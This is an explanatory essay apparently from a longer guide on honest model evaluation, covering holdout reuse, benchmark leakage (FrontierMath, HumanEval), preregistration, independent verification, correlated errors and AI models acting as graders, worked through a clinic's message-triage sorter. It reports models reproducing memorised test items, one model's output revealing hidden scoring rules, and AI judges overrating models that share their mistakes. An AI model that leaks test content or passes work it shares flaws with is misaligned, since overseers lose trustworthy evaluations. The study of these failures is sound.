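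An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated data in which none of 10,000 variables had any connection with the label. Their simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training data and the holdout set (data kept back for testing). The analyst then combined 500 of them into a model and measured over 63% accuracy on the same holdout set, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The holdout set had 10,000 items, enough to measure the accuracy of 10,000 models to within about 2.5 percentage points of their true accuracy if the models had been chosen beforehand.

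### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

If exact scores reveal too much, whoever holds the test items can reveal less. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout, that works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a model.
2. The algorithm scores it on the training data and on the hidden data, and compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, plus a little random noise.
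3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the hidden score with noise added, and takes one off a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with meaningless variables. When 20 of the variables carried information, the analyst still found a good model.

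The formal guarantee needs a great deal of data, though. Under the published formula, checking 20 models to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 4.5 million hidden items, even with a budget of one. Testing each model on its own fresh set would take about 27,000 items in total. The guarantee saves data only for someone who wants to check thousands of models. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than their proof requires.

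Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler because a leaderboard needs to show only each participant's best score:

1. The participant submits a model, and the host scores it on hidden items.
2. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than a set step, the host publishes it, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, the host repeats the previous best.

Participants therefore can't learn from small changes in the score. In one version, the step adjusts automatically. It equals the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference between the new model and the old one, divided by √n. If two versions of the clinic's sorter differ in correctness on 40 of the 500 messages, the step is about 1.3 points, so the new version must get at least seven more messages right than the old one.

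Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, through the Ladder, which ranked them almost exactly as Kaggle had. Under the random-guessing attack, Kaggle's method soon gave scores that were far too good, while the Ladder's were only slightly off. The protection weakens if one participant opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

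For 500 items and 20 submissions, the Ladder's formal guarantee still allows an error of almost 40 points. A small team can get a lower limit if the person holding the test set reports only "pass" or "fail" and testing ends at the first pass. The engineer then reaches a fifth model only after four failures, so the feedback before that model is always the same. This means 20 tests can involve only 20 possible models, and the limit stays at 8.2 points. Dwork and colleagues use similar reasoning in a second algorithm, SparseValidate. The team still has to keep the number of tries small, because a weak model can pass by luck when only 41 messages are urgent.

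### What happens when people reuse a test set

In practice, reusing a test set has done less damage than the worst cases suggest. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle shows participants their scores on one part of the hidden answers throughout the contest and uses the other part to decide the winner. If participants had overfitted to the scores they saw, their models would have done clearly worse on the other part. The gap was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy, even among the best entries.

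The exceptions are more relevant to the clinic. One competition had only 90 items in its public test set, and another had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. The clinic has 41 urgent messages, and several may come from the same patient.

Researchers have also collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that computer-vision papers had reused for years. According to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but models kept their ranking, and differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) supports this explanation by pointing out that scores changed by a comparable amount for models that predate ImageNet and so could not have overfitted to it.

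Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure how much choosing settings on the test set raises the score. In each run they tried 30 random settings and picked the best one twice, first by its score on separate validation data and then by its score on the test set. Picking on the test set raised the score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small set of sentence pairs. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same settings. The ranking of models hardly changed between the two methods.

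Part of the explanation is that models for the same task tend to make the same predictions, a point Fregonara and colleagues take from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Testing one more model therefore reveals little new information, just as correlated errors shrank the expected excess of the best of 20 scores.

Fregonara and colleagues encourage researchers who tune on the test set to say so openly. This is sensible advice for ranking models, since tuning raises those researchers' scores by similar amounts. But the clinic has to compare one model with a fixed requirement, and an extra 1.5 points could turn 84% into a pass. The experiment also used randomly chosen settings. An engineer who reads each failure and adjusts the prompt to fix it may overfit much faster.

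### Test items in the training data

Training on the test items can inflate a score far more than choosing between models on their test scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a test question. Some then produced other questions from the same test, with answers, that had not been in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions.

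When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh because ERNIE might have solved some of those items anyway, but it also misses items that the model had memorised and did not reproduce.

Hidden scoring rules may leak too. The same paper reports that in 23% of attempts at a test for AI agents, the output of the model Kimi K3.1 included rules that appear only in the test's hidden part, while its predecessor's never did.

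A public model is unlikely to have been trained on a clinic's private messages, which is a good reason to test on those messages rather than on a public benchmark. But the messages stay private only if the team avoids sending them to outside services that may keep a copy.

### Who held the FrontierMath problems

It matters whether whoever holds the sealed items has a stake in the result. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI then reported a record score on it for its o3 model. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to that funding.

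According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, which Epoch was still completing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement publicly, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement.

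In its reply on LessWrong, Epoch described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. An outsider could not verify this, and a company that has the solutions can also use them to choose between versions of a model without training on them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's reporting was accurate. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

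Later results give no sign that access helped a newer model. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in the benchmark's hardest tier, and Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of those held back. That is 25% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11% of those it had. Eight problems are too few to establish whether access helped, and they don't show how o3 got its score, but the comparison would have been impossible without the holdout set.

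Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. For a later benchmark of unsolved problems, it sells access to the programs that check solutions, and commits on its *FrontierMath* page to granting that access uniformly and to no one exclusively. But the original arrangement was still in place in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page listed OpenAI as having exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

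### How benchmark keepers hold private sets

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles called ARC-AGI, divides its tasks into three sets by how widely it shares them. Anyone can download the public set. Many commercial models run only on outside servers, so ARC Prize tests them by sending a "semi-private" set to those servers. It requires the companies to retain no data but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It uses the third set, which only a few trusted parties can access, for its competition.

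ARC Prize gives sponsors no access to its semi-private or private tasks. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab take no part in decisions about testing it. ARC Prize also tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool, which limits repeated testing.

When outside developers submit a system for verification, ARC Prize compares its public and semi-private scores. It has published in advance the largest gap it allows between them: 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit looks very strict. The semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so 3 points is fewer than four tasks, and an honest entry could easily exceed the limit by chance.

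The clinic can keep its test set from the engineer more simply, because its open-weight model runs on the clinic's own computer. The engineer hands over the model, and the clinic's medical director runs a script that tests it on messages the engineer never receives. Hiding only the labels, as Kaggle does, would not be enough. An engineer who reads a message about chest pain can guess its label immediately, unlike the answer to a FrontierMath problem, which may take a mathematician days to find.

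A lone builder may have nobody else to hold the test items. The best substitute is to freeze the model and test it on messages that arrive afterwards, since the builder cannot tune it to messages that patients have not written yet. The builder could still change the model during the test, so it helps to send someone a hash of the model's files at the start.

### Evidence on plans fixed in advance

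Even with a sealed test set, a team can still choose its metric after seeing the scores. Medical researchers try to prevent this by registering a trial's main outcome in a public database. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

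Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level.

But every registered trial in the sample was a later one, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of other changes around 2000. Routine heart care improved, so new treatments had less to add. The funding institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show cause and effect.

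The timing of registration is another weakness. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin required only that a trial register before publication, so some may have registered years after they began. A low success rate is also common in very large trials. Of the 120 reviewed in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

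Psychologists have tested a stronger arrangement called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results are known. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

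This gap reflects more than the effect of fixing the plan. Registered reports also get failed studies published, which would lower the share of positive results even if no researcher had adjusted an analysis. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

*Preregistration in practice* (2023) compared 193 psychology studies with plans posted in advance, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies without plans. The studies with plans had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower. One possible reason is that researchers can post a plan and then depart from it without anyone checking. A small team should therefore give a copy of its plan to someone outside the team, who can compare it with the final report.

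### A test plan for the clinic

The engineer has already seen the 500 old messages, so they can no longer serve as a sealed set. The team can keep using them for tuning and write the following plan for the real test.

| Item | What the team fixes before the test |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 1.0, with its prompt and settings. The engineer sends a hash of the files to the medical director. |
| Use | The sorter moves urgent messages to the top of the queue. A nurse still reads every message by evening. |
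| Test messages | All messages that arrive after the freeze, in order, until 200 are urgent (about 2,400 in all). Requests about bills and appointments stay in. |
| Labels | A clinician from outside the team labels each message without seeing the sorter's answer. A second clinician settles the doubtful ones. |
| Custody | The medical director holds the messages and labels until the result is final. |
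| Main measure | Sensitivity |
| Release threshold | The sorter flags at least 170 of the 200 urgent messages and no more than 15% of the others. |
| Unreadable answers | Count as "not urgent" |
| Number of looks | One. If version 1.0 fails, the next version needs new messages. |
| Also reported | Results for messages from parents, results with one message per patient, and every change to the plan |
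| Decision | The medical director approves the release or refuses it in writing. |

A sorter that truly catches 80% of urgent messages has about a 5% chance of catching the 170 needed to pass. One that catches 87% has an 83% chance, and one that catches 90% is almost certain to pass. A sorter that catches exactly 85% would fail nearly half the time, so the team should aim higher than the requirement before it runs its one test.

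Most of the work is labelling. At half a minute per message, 2,400 messages take 20 hours, and a clinic that receives 40 messages a day would need two months to collect them. If the clinic can't spare the time, it can stop at 41 urgent messages and report how uncertain the result is. Catching 35 of 41 meets the 85% requirement, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%.

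### Wrong items, wrong metric, wrong use

A sealed test can still contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. Secrecy probably lets such errors last longer because few outsiders can check the problems.

Hidden scoring rules can also be unfair. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task to write a harmony in the style of Bach, where the hidden test checks four vocal ranges that are not in the instructions, so a good answer could fail. The clinic can reduce this risk by having its second clinician review a random sample of the labels before the sorter runs.

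The team can also commit to the wrong metric. If the plan had required 90% accuracy, for instance, a program that never flagged anything would have passed. A team that discovers a mistake like this should correct the plan, even though the change may raise suspicion, because keeping a bad metric would not protect patients. It should record the date, the reason and any results it had already seen.

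The way a model is used can also change after the test. If a second clinic buys the sorter but lets unflagged messages wait three days, that clinic needs a new plan with a higher threshold.

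## Independent testing methods and AI reviewers

Even with a sealed test set and a fixed plan, one person who writes the specification, the labelling guide and the scoring program may put the same misunderstanding into all three. Software engineers try to catch such mistakes through independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which other people test a program with other tools.

### What software engineers mean by independence

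IEEE 1012, the main standard for verification and validation, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence (IEEE, 2025). The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of NASA's Space Shuttle software, explains what each requires.

Technical independence means that the checkers did not help develop the system and work out for themselves what it should do. They also use their own tools, or separately test any they share with the developers, because a faulty shared tool could hide the same error from both groups. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test, how and when, and which problems to pursue. It should report its findings to the developers and management at the same time. Financial independence means that someone outside the development team controls the checkers' budget,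 so nobody can stop an awkward investigation by diverting its funding.

Few projects have all three in full, and the National Academies describe four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation that reports to a part of the customer not involved in development | Technical, managerial and financial |
| Modified | A separate company, but the same manager directs and pays both companies | Some technical and managerial |
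| Internal | Another group in the developer's company, under a different manager | Some technical and managerial |
| Embedded | Colleagues under the same manager as the developers | None in the strict sense |

The US Navy had one naval laboratory write the software for its Trident submarines and another check it, which is the classical arrangement. The clinic's three-person team could manage only the embedded arrangement, which depends entirely on the checker's diligence and integrity.

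NASA requires IV&V for human spaceflight, for projects costing more than $1 billion and for some smaller ones. According to NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, the organisation doing IV&V must have all three kinds of independence and can't belong to a company associated with the developer. For small projects that need IV&V, NASA suggests concentrating on the most critical functions and using automated tools and peer review.

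NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) has checkers ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond under adverse conditions. The clinic's 500-message test mostly addresses the first two questions. To test the response to adverse conditions, a checker might send the sorter an empty message, a message full of typing errors, or one in which the patient mentions chest pain only after a long complaint about parking.

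For software less critical than a spacecraft's, testers use a simpler scale. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of an international exam for software testers, distinguishes four levels of independence: none for authors who test their own work, some for teammates, high for testers elsewhere in the organisation, and very high for outsiders. The scale ranks testers only by their distance from the author, so a teammate who writes new tests from the specification may find more defects than an outsider who reruns the author's tests.

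Aviation rules specify which tasks need a second person. *AC 20-115D*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers the use of DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft. Some of the standard's objectives require independence, meaning that whoever verifies an item, such as a requirement or a piece of code, did not write it. Two engineers can therefore check each other's work, provided they record who wrote and who checked each item. DO-178C has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* counts 33 that require independence, while other summaries count 30. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, Rapita counts 5 of 26 objectives that require it.

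The tools used for testing should be checked too. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), an unofficial paper from a user group, recommends that for software tools in the two most demanding categories, someone other than the tool's developer should write the validation cases. The clinic could apply this to the engineer's scoring script by having the nurse write ten made-up answers, score them by hand and compare the results with the script's scores.

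### Does independent testing find more faults?

Organisations that use IV&V generally believe it works. NASA reports that its programme found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well after they began operating, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. Air Force representatives told the National Academies' committee that IV&V had found errors others would have overlooked, and that a capable checking team also made developers more careful.

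These accounts come from organisations that run or pay for IV&V, and they include no comparison with similar projects that didn't use it. NASA also argues that rigorous IV&V could have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999 because of a unit conversion error. That is plausible, but hindsight can make the error seem easier to find than it may have been. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, call the lack of independence a "recipe for failure", a claim stronger than this evidence supports.

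Glenford Myers (1978), in *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, had 59 experienced professionals look for errors in a small program by seven methods. The most effective methods used pairs of people who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. Nobody tested their own program, so the experiment shows the value of a second tester but doesn't measure how much programmers miss in their own work.

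Selby, Basili and Baker (1987) came closer in *Cleanroom Software Development*. Fifteen teams of three people built the same system. In ten teams, the programmers could not run their own code and someone else tested it, while the other five teams worked conventionally. The ten teams' programs met the requirements more completely and passed a higher share of realistic tests. Those teams also used more formal specification and design methods, so the experiment can't separate the effect of independent testing from that of more careful design, but it does show that teams of three can work this way.

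Developers also have good reason to test their own code. ISTQB says they can find many defects efficiently because they know the code. For example, the clinic's engineer knows that the program cuts off very long messages and can test that in a minute, while an outsider might not think to try. Separation can also make developers feel less responsible for quality, and independent testers can become a bottleneck. Air Force representatives told the National Academies that the further the checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive.

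ISTQB therefore recommends several levels of independence on most projects. Developers test the parts, a test team tests the whole system, and future users decide whether to accept it. At the clinic, the engineer should fix the obvious faults before a second person spends time on the sorter.

### How much a second checker adds

A second checker helps only by catching flaws that the first one misses. Suppose each misses a given flaw with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². If their misses have a correlation of r, the chance is higher by their covariance, which is r times the variance of a single miss, p(1 − p):

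P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The table shows what happens to 100 flaws when each checker misses 30%.

| Correlation r | Flaws both miss | Flaws the second checker adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.25 | about 14 | about 16 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

Rearranging the formula shows that the second checker catches a fraction (1 − p)(1 − r) of what the first one missed. A correlation of r = 0.5 therefore halves that fraction compared with no correlation, whatever p is.

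A less skilled checker who makes different mistakes can be the better choice. If the first checker misses 30% of flaws and the second misses 50%, independently of the first, both miss 15%. Two checkers who each miss 30%, with misses correlated at 0.5, both miss 19.5%. The less skilled checker is therefore the better choice as long as they miss fewer than 65% of flaws. For the clinic, a receptionist who reads patients' messages every day may add more than a second engineer with the same training as the first.

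Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose three-quarters of the flaws are easy, and each checker misses 10% of them. The rest are hard, and each checker misses 90%. Each checker then misses 30% of all flaws, so both would miss 9% if their misses were uncorrelated. Instead, both miss 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9², or 21%, a correlation of 0.57. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that independently written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were uncorrelated, whenever some inputs are harder than others.

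A different method can change which flaws are hard to find. Suppose the second checker uses a method that misses about 37% of the flaws that were easy for the first checker, but only 10% of those that were hard. This checker also misses 30% overall, yet the two miss only 5% together. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to cover this case and showed that checkers using deliberately different methods can miss fewer flaws together than they would if their misses were independent.

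### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers once hoped to make software highly reliable by having several teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. In their calculations, they often assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

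Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. The programs were good, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

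On average, each program failed about 700 times in a million tests. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once.

The correlation behind this shortfall was tiny. When each program's failure rate is 0.0007, a correlation of only 0.02 raises the chance that two programs fail together from about 0.5 in a million to about 14 in a million. When failures are this rare, even a slight correlation accounts for nearly all the joint failures. If the correlation stays the same, halving each program's failure rate only about halves the joint failures, whereas it would cut them to a quarter if the programs failed independently.

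Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Keeping the programmers apart could not prevent either problem.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had pioneered this use of several program versions, objected with his colleagues that the experiment's development process was too loose, and that a more rigorous specification and stricter rules for the teams would have prevented many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent and had never concluded that multiple versions were useless.

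A better process may well reduce the correlation, as the critics say, but Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to careful teams too, since some inputs will still be harder than others. A later experiment for NASA with 20 programs from four universities, published in 1991, also found more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Eckhardt co-wrote that paper, so it wasn't an entirely separate check.

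### When one AI model grades another

An AI model is an attractive second checker for a small team because it is cheap, returns results within minutes and has no financial stake in the company. Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers. But the grader and the model it grades were trained on much of the same text, so their mistakes may be correlated.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families to judge, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version with known answers, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

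Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. The control was needed because a judge might reasonably prefer a similar model that is more accurate. The correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and similarity had a larger effect for small judges. This bias is broader than the better-known tendency of models to prefer their own answers, because a judge can also favour another company's model that makes similar mistakes.

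They measured similarity with a score based on how often two models agree beyond what chance would produce. It extends an older measure, error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models "agree" on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions by chance, so high raw agreement is little evidence that their errors are related. If the two have the same accuracy, k equals r in the joint-miss formula. The newer score also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident the model is.

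In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. For 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

When one model grades another without an answer key, shared mistakes inflate the score, because the judge marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong.

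Choosing a reviewer from another company only partly avoids shared errors. After allowing for accuracy and other traits, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 in the second. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points in the second set. Most of the agreement therefore remained even when models had no obvious connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

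In both studies, more accurate models also shared more errors. If this continues, better AI reviewers will miss fewer flaws, but a larger share of the flaws they miss will be ones the model under test also misses.

### Faulty answer keys and majority votes

Part of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to have made the same mistake. Suppose 3% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong and the models' real errors are independent. Two models that each truly answer 78% of the questions correctly will then give the same "wrong" answer in about 47% of the cases where both are marked wrong. For two models that are each 95% accurate, the figure is about 89%, because most of the questions that both appear to get wrong have a faulty key.

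Wrong answer keys could therefore partly explain why more accurate models share more errors. They are less likely to explain the extra agreement between models from the same company, since they should affect all equally accurate pairs similarly. Kim and colleagues also compared 20 models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings and again found correlated errors. But people disagree about applicants, so any oddity in the human ratings would also look like an error the models share.

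*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and sometimes all gave the same answer. The cause could be a misconception shared by the models or an error in the answer key, and someone would have to read the questions to find out.

This explanation can account for less in a newer test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models matched the answer key, so all 15 rejected the key on at most 1.6%.

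The researchers also let the 15 models vote. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. They attribute the difference to correlated errors, but the comparison also favours the best model, because they picked it after seeing the scores and the vote gave weaker models the same weight as stronger ones. Even so, a team should not count each AI reviewer that agrees as separate evidence.

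Goel and colleagues tested judges from 2024, and today's best models are far more capable, so the exact figures probably don't apply to them. The Colombian result suggests that shared errors persist in 2026, but a team has to measure how many errors its own reviewer shares.

### AI code review

Many companies also use AI to review code, where the task is to comment on possible faults in a proposed change rather than to choose an answer. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan et al., 2025) examines a tool used at the appliance maker Beko and based on PR-Agent, an open-source program that sends code to a language model. Developers resolved 73.8% of its comments, and most of those surveyed reported a minor improvement in code quality. But the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

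A resolved comment is weak evidence that the tool prevented a fault. The comment may have been about a variable's name, or the developer may have complied because it was quicker than arguing. The study also couldn't count the faults that both the tool and the developer missed, which matter most for a second checker.

Models can also be worse at correcting errors they treat as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own earlier output or in the user's message. The 14 open models tested were much worse at correcting the error in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this blind spot, so the models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. The experiment covered models that don't reason at length before answering, so current models may do better.

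### Can an AI model be the second person?

An AI reviewer can provide independence of method, and some independence of knowledge if it does not see the builder's notes, but not independence of people. Under the bank rules on effective challenge, a reviewer also needs the standing to get a model changed. An AI reviewer lacks that standing because the builder can end the session if it objects.

The builder also chooses the AI reviewer, writes its instructions and decides how often to run it. Rerunning the reviewer until it approves is much like testing many versions and keeping the best score. A reviewer with a 30% chance of approving a seriously flawed sorter has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five independent runs. The builder might honestly see each rerun as an attempt to improve the instructions. The team should specify the reviewing model, its instructions and the number of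 runs in the test plan, and keep every output.

Within these limits, an AI reviewer is much better than no second check, provided the team sets it up so that its errors differ from the builder's as much as possible.

The reviewer should come from a different model family than both the model under test and any AI assistant that helped write the code. Evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that this reduces shared errors only modestly, but it costs almost nothing. The clinic can run a second open-weight model on its own computer to keep patients' messages private.

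Kim and colleagues advise checking each combination of judge and model against known answers. To do this, a clinician at the clinic could plant 40 labelling errors among the old messages. Suppose the nurse and the AI reviewer each miss 12 of them, including the same seven. Then p is 0.3, the share missed by both is 0.175, and r is (0.175 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.4. Forty errors give only a rough estimate, but the test would show whether the reviewer mostly misses the same errors as the nurse.

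The reviewer should also start in a fresh session, without the builder's reasoning. If the engineer's notes explain why 12 excluded messages were "obviously spam", the reviewer may accept the explanation instead of reading the messages. The National Academies similarly ask human checkers to form their own view of the problem before hearing the developers' solution. The team should therefore give the reviewer only the specification, the data and the outputs, without model names, and share the notes only after the first review, as it would with a human grader.

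Tests should come from the specification, not from the code. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, whose company verifies aviation software, warns that tests generated from code may check only what the program does, not what it should do. This is an easy mistake to make with an AI assistant. Suppose the clinic's program silently drops everything after the first 1,000 characters of a message. An assistant that reads the code may write a test confirming that the program cuts messages at 1,000 characters, and the program will pass. If the assistant sees only the requirement to flag every urgent message, it might instead put "my chest hurts" at the end of a long message, which would reveal the error.

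The specification can still be wrong. If it never mentions parents writing for their children, even an excellent AI reviewer may write no tests for that case. Someone who knows the clinic should read the specification and the list of tests before anyone runs the tests.

Finally, a person should check a random sample of the cases where the model and the AI reviewer agree, as well as the disagreements. The disagreements are fewer and more likely to contain errors, but they don't include the flaws that both checkers miss. With p at 0.3 and r at 0.5, exactly one checker catches 21 of every 100 flaws, and both miss 19.5.

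Suppose the sorter and the AI reviewer both classify 1,900 of the clinic's 2,400 new messages as harmless, but 20 of those are urgent. A clinician who reads 100 of the 1,900 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one urgent message. Reading 300 raises the chance to 97% and takes two and a half hours at half a minute per message. If those 300 included three urgent messages, the estimate for all 1,900 would be about 19, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 55, so the clinic would have to read the remaining 1,600 before reporting a sensitivity. The nurse should not do this check alone, because the sorter was trained on the nurse's labels and may repeat the nurse's mistakes.

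## Paying outside evaluators without biasing them

The clinic's team could also hire an outside evaluator, who had no part in building the sorter and would bring different methods. But the team would choose the evaluator, pay them and decide whether to hire them again. This would give the evaluator reasons to judge the sorter leniently, even if nobody asks them to.

### How a client can influence an evaluator

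The most obvious pressure on an outside evaluator is the fear of losing the client. Suppose an evaluator charges $10,000 per test and a client who returns orders four more. If an unfavourable report cuts the chance of that repeat business from 90% to 30%, it costs the evaluator an average of 0.6 × $40,000, or $24,000, which is more than twice the fee for the first test. Paying that fee in advance does not help, because the money at stake is in the later contracts.

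Credit ratings offer some evidence that the money an evaluator stands to lose affects its judgments. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

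An evaluator may also sell the client other services, such as repairing the faults it finds. The evaluator could then be biased toward a lenient report to protect a larger contract, or toward a harsh one to create more repair work. US law limits the other services that financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

The hope of being hired by the developer affects individual evaluators more than evaluation firms. An evaluator who wants to work for the developer has a personal reason to please it, and their current employer may not know this.

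Shared views can bias a test even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. If the two trained together and worry about the same risks, they may both overlook other risks. Duflo and colleagues also mention work by Bazerman, Loewenstein and other psychologists suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

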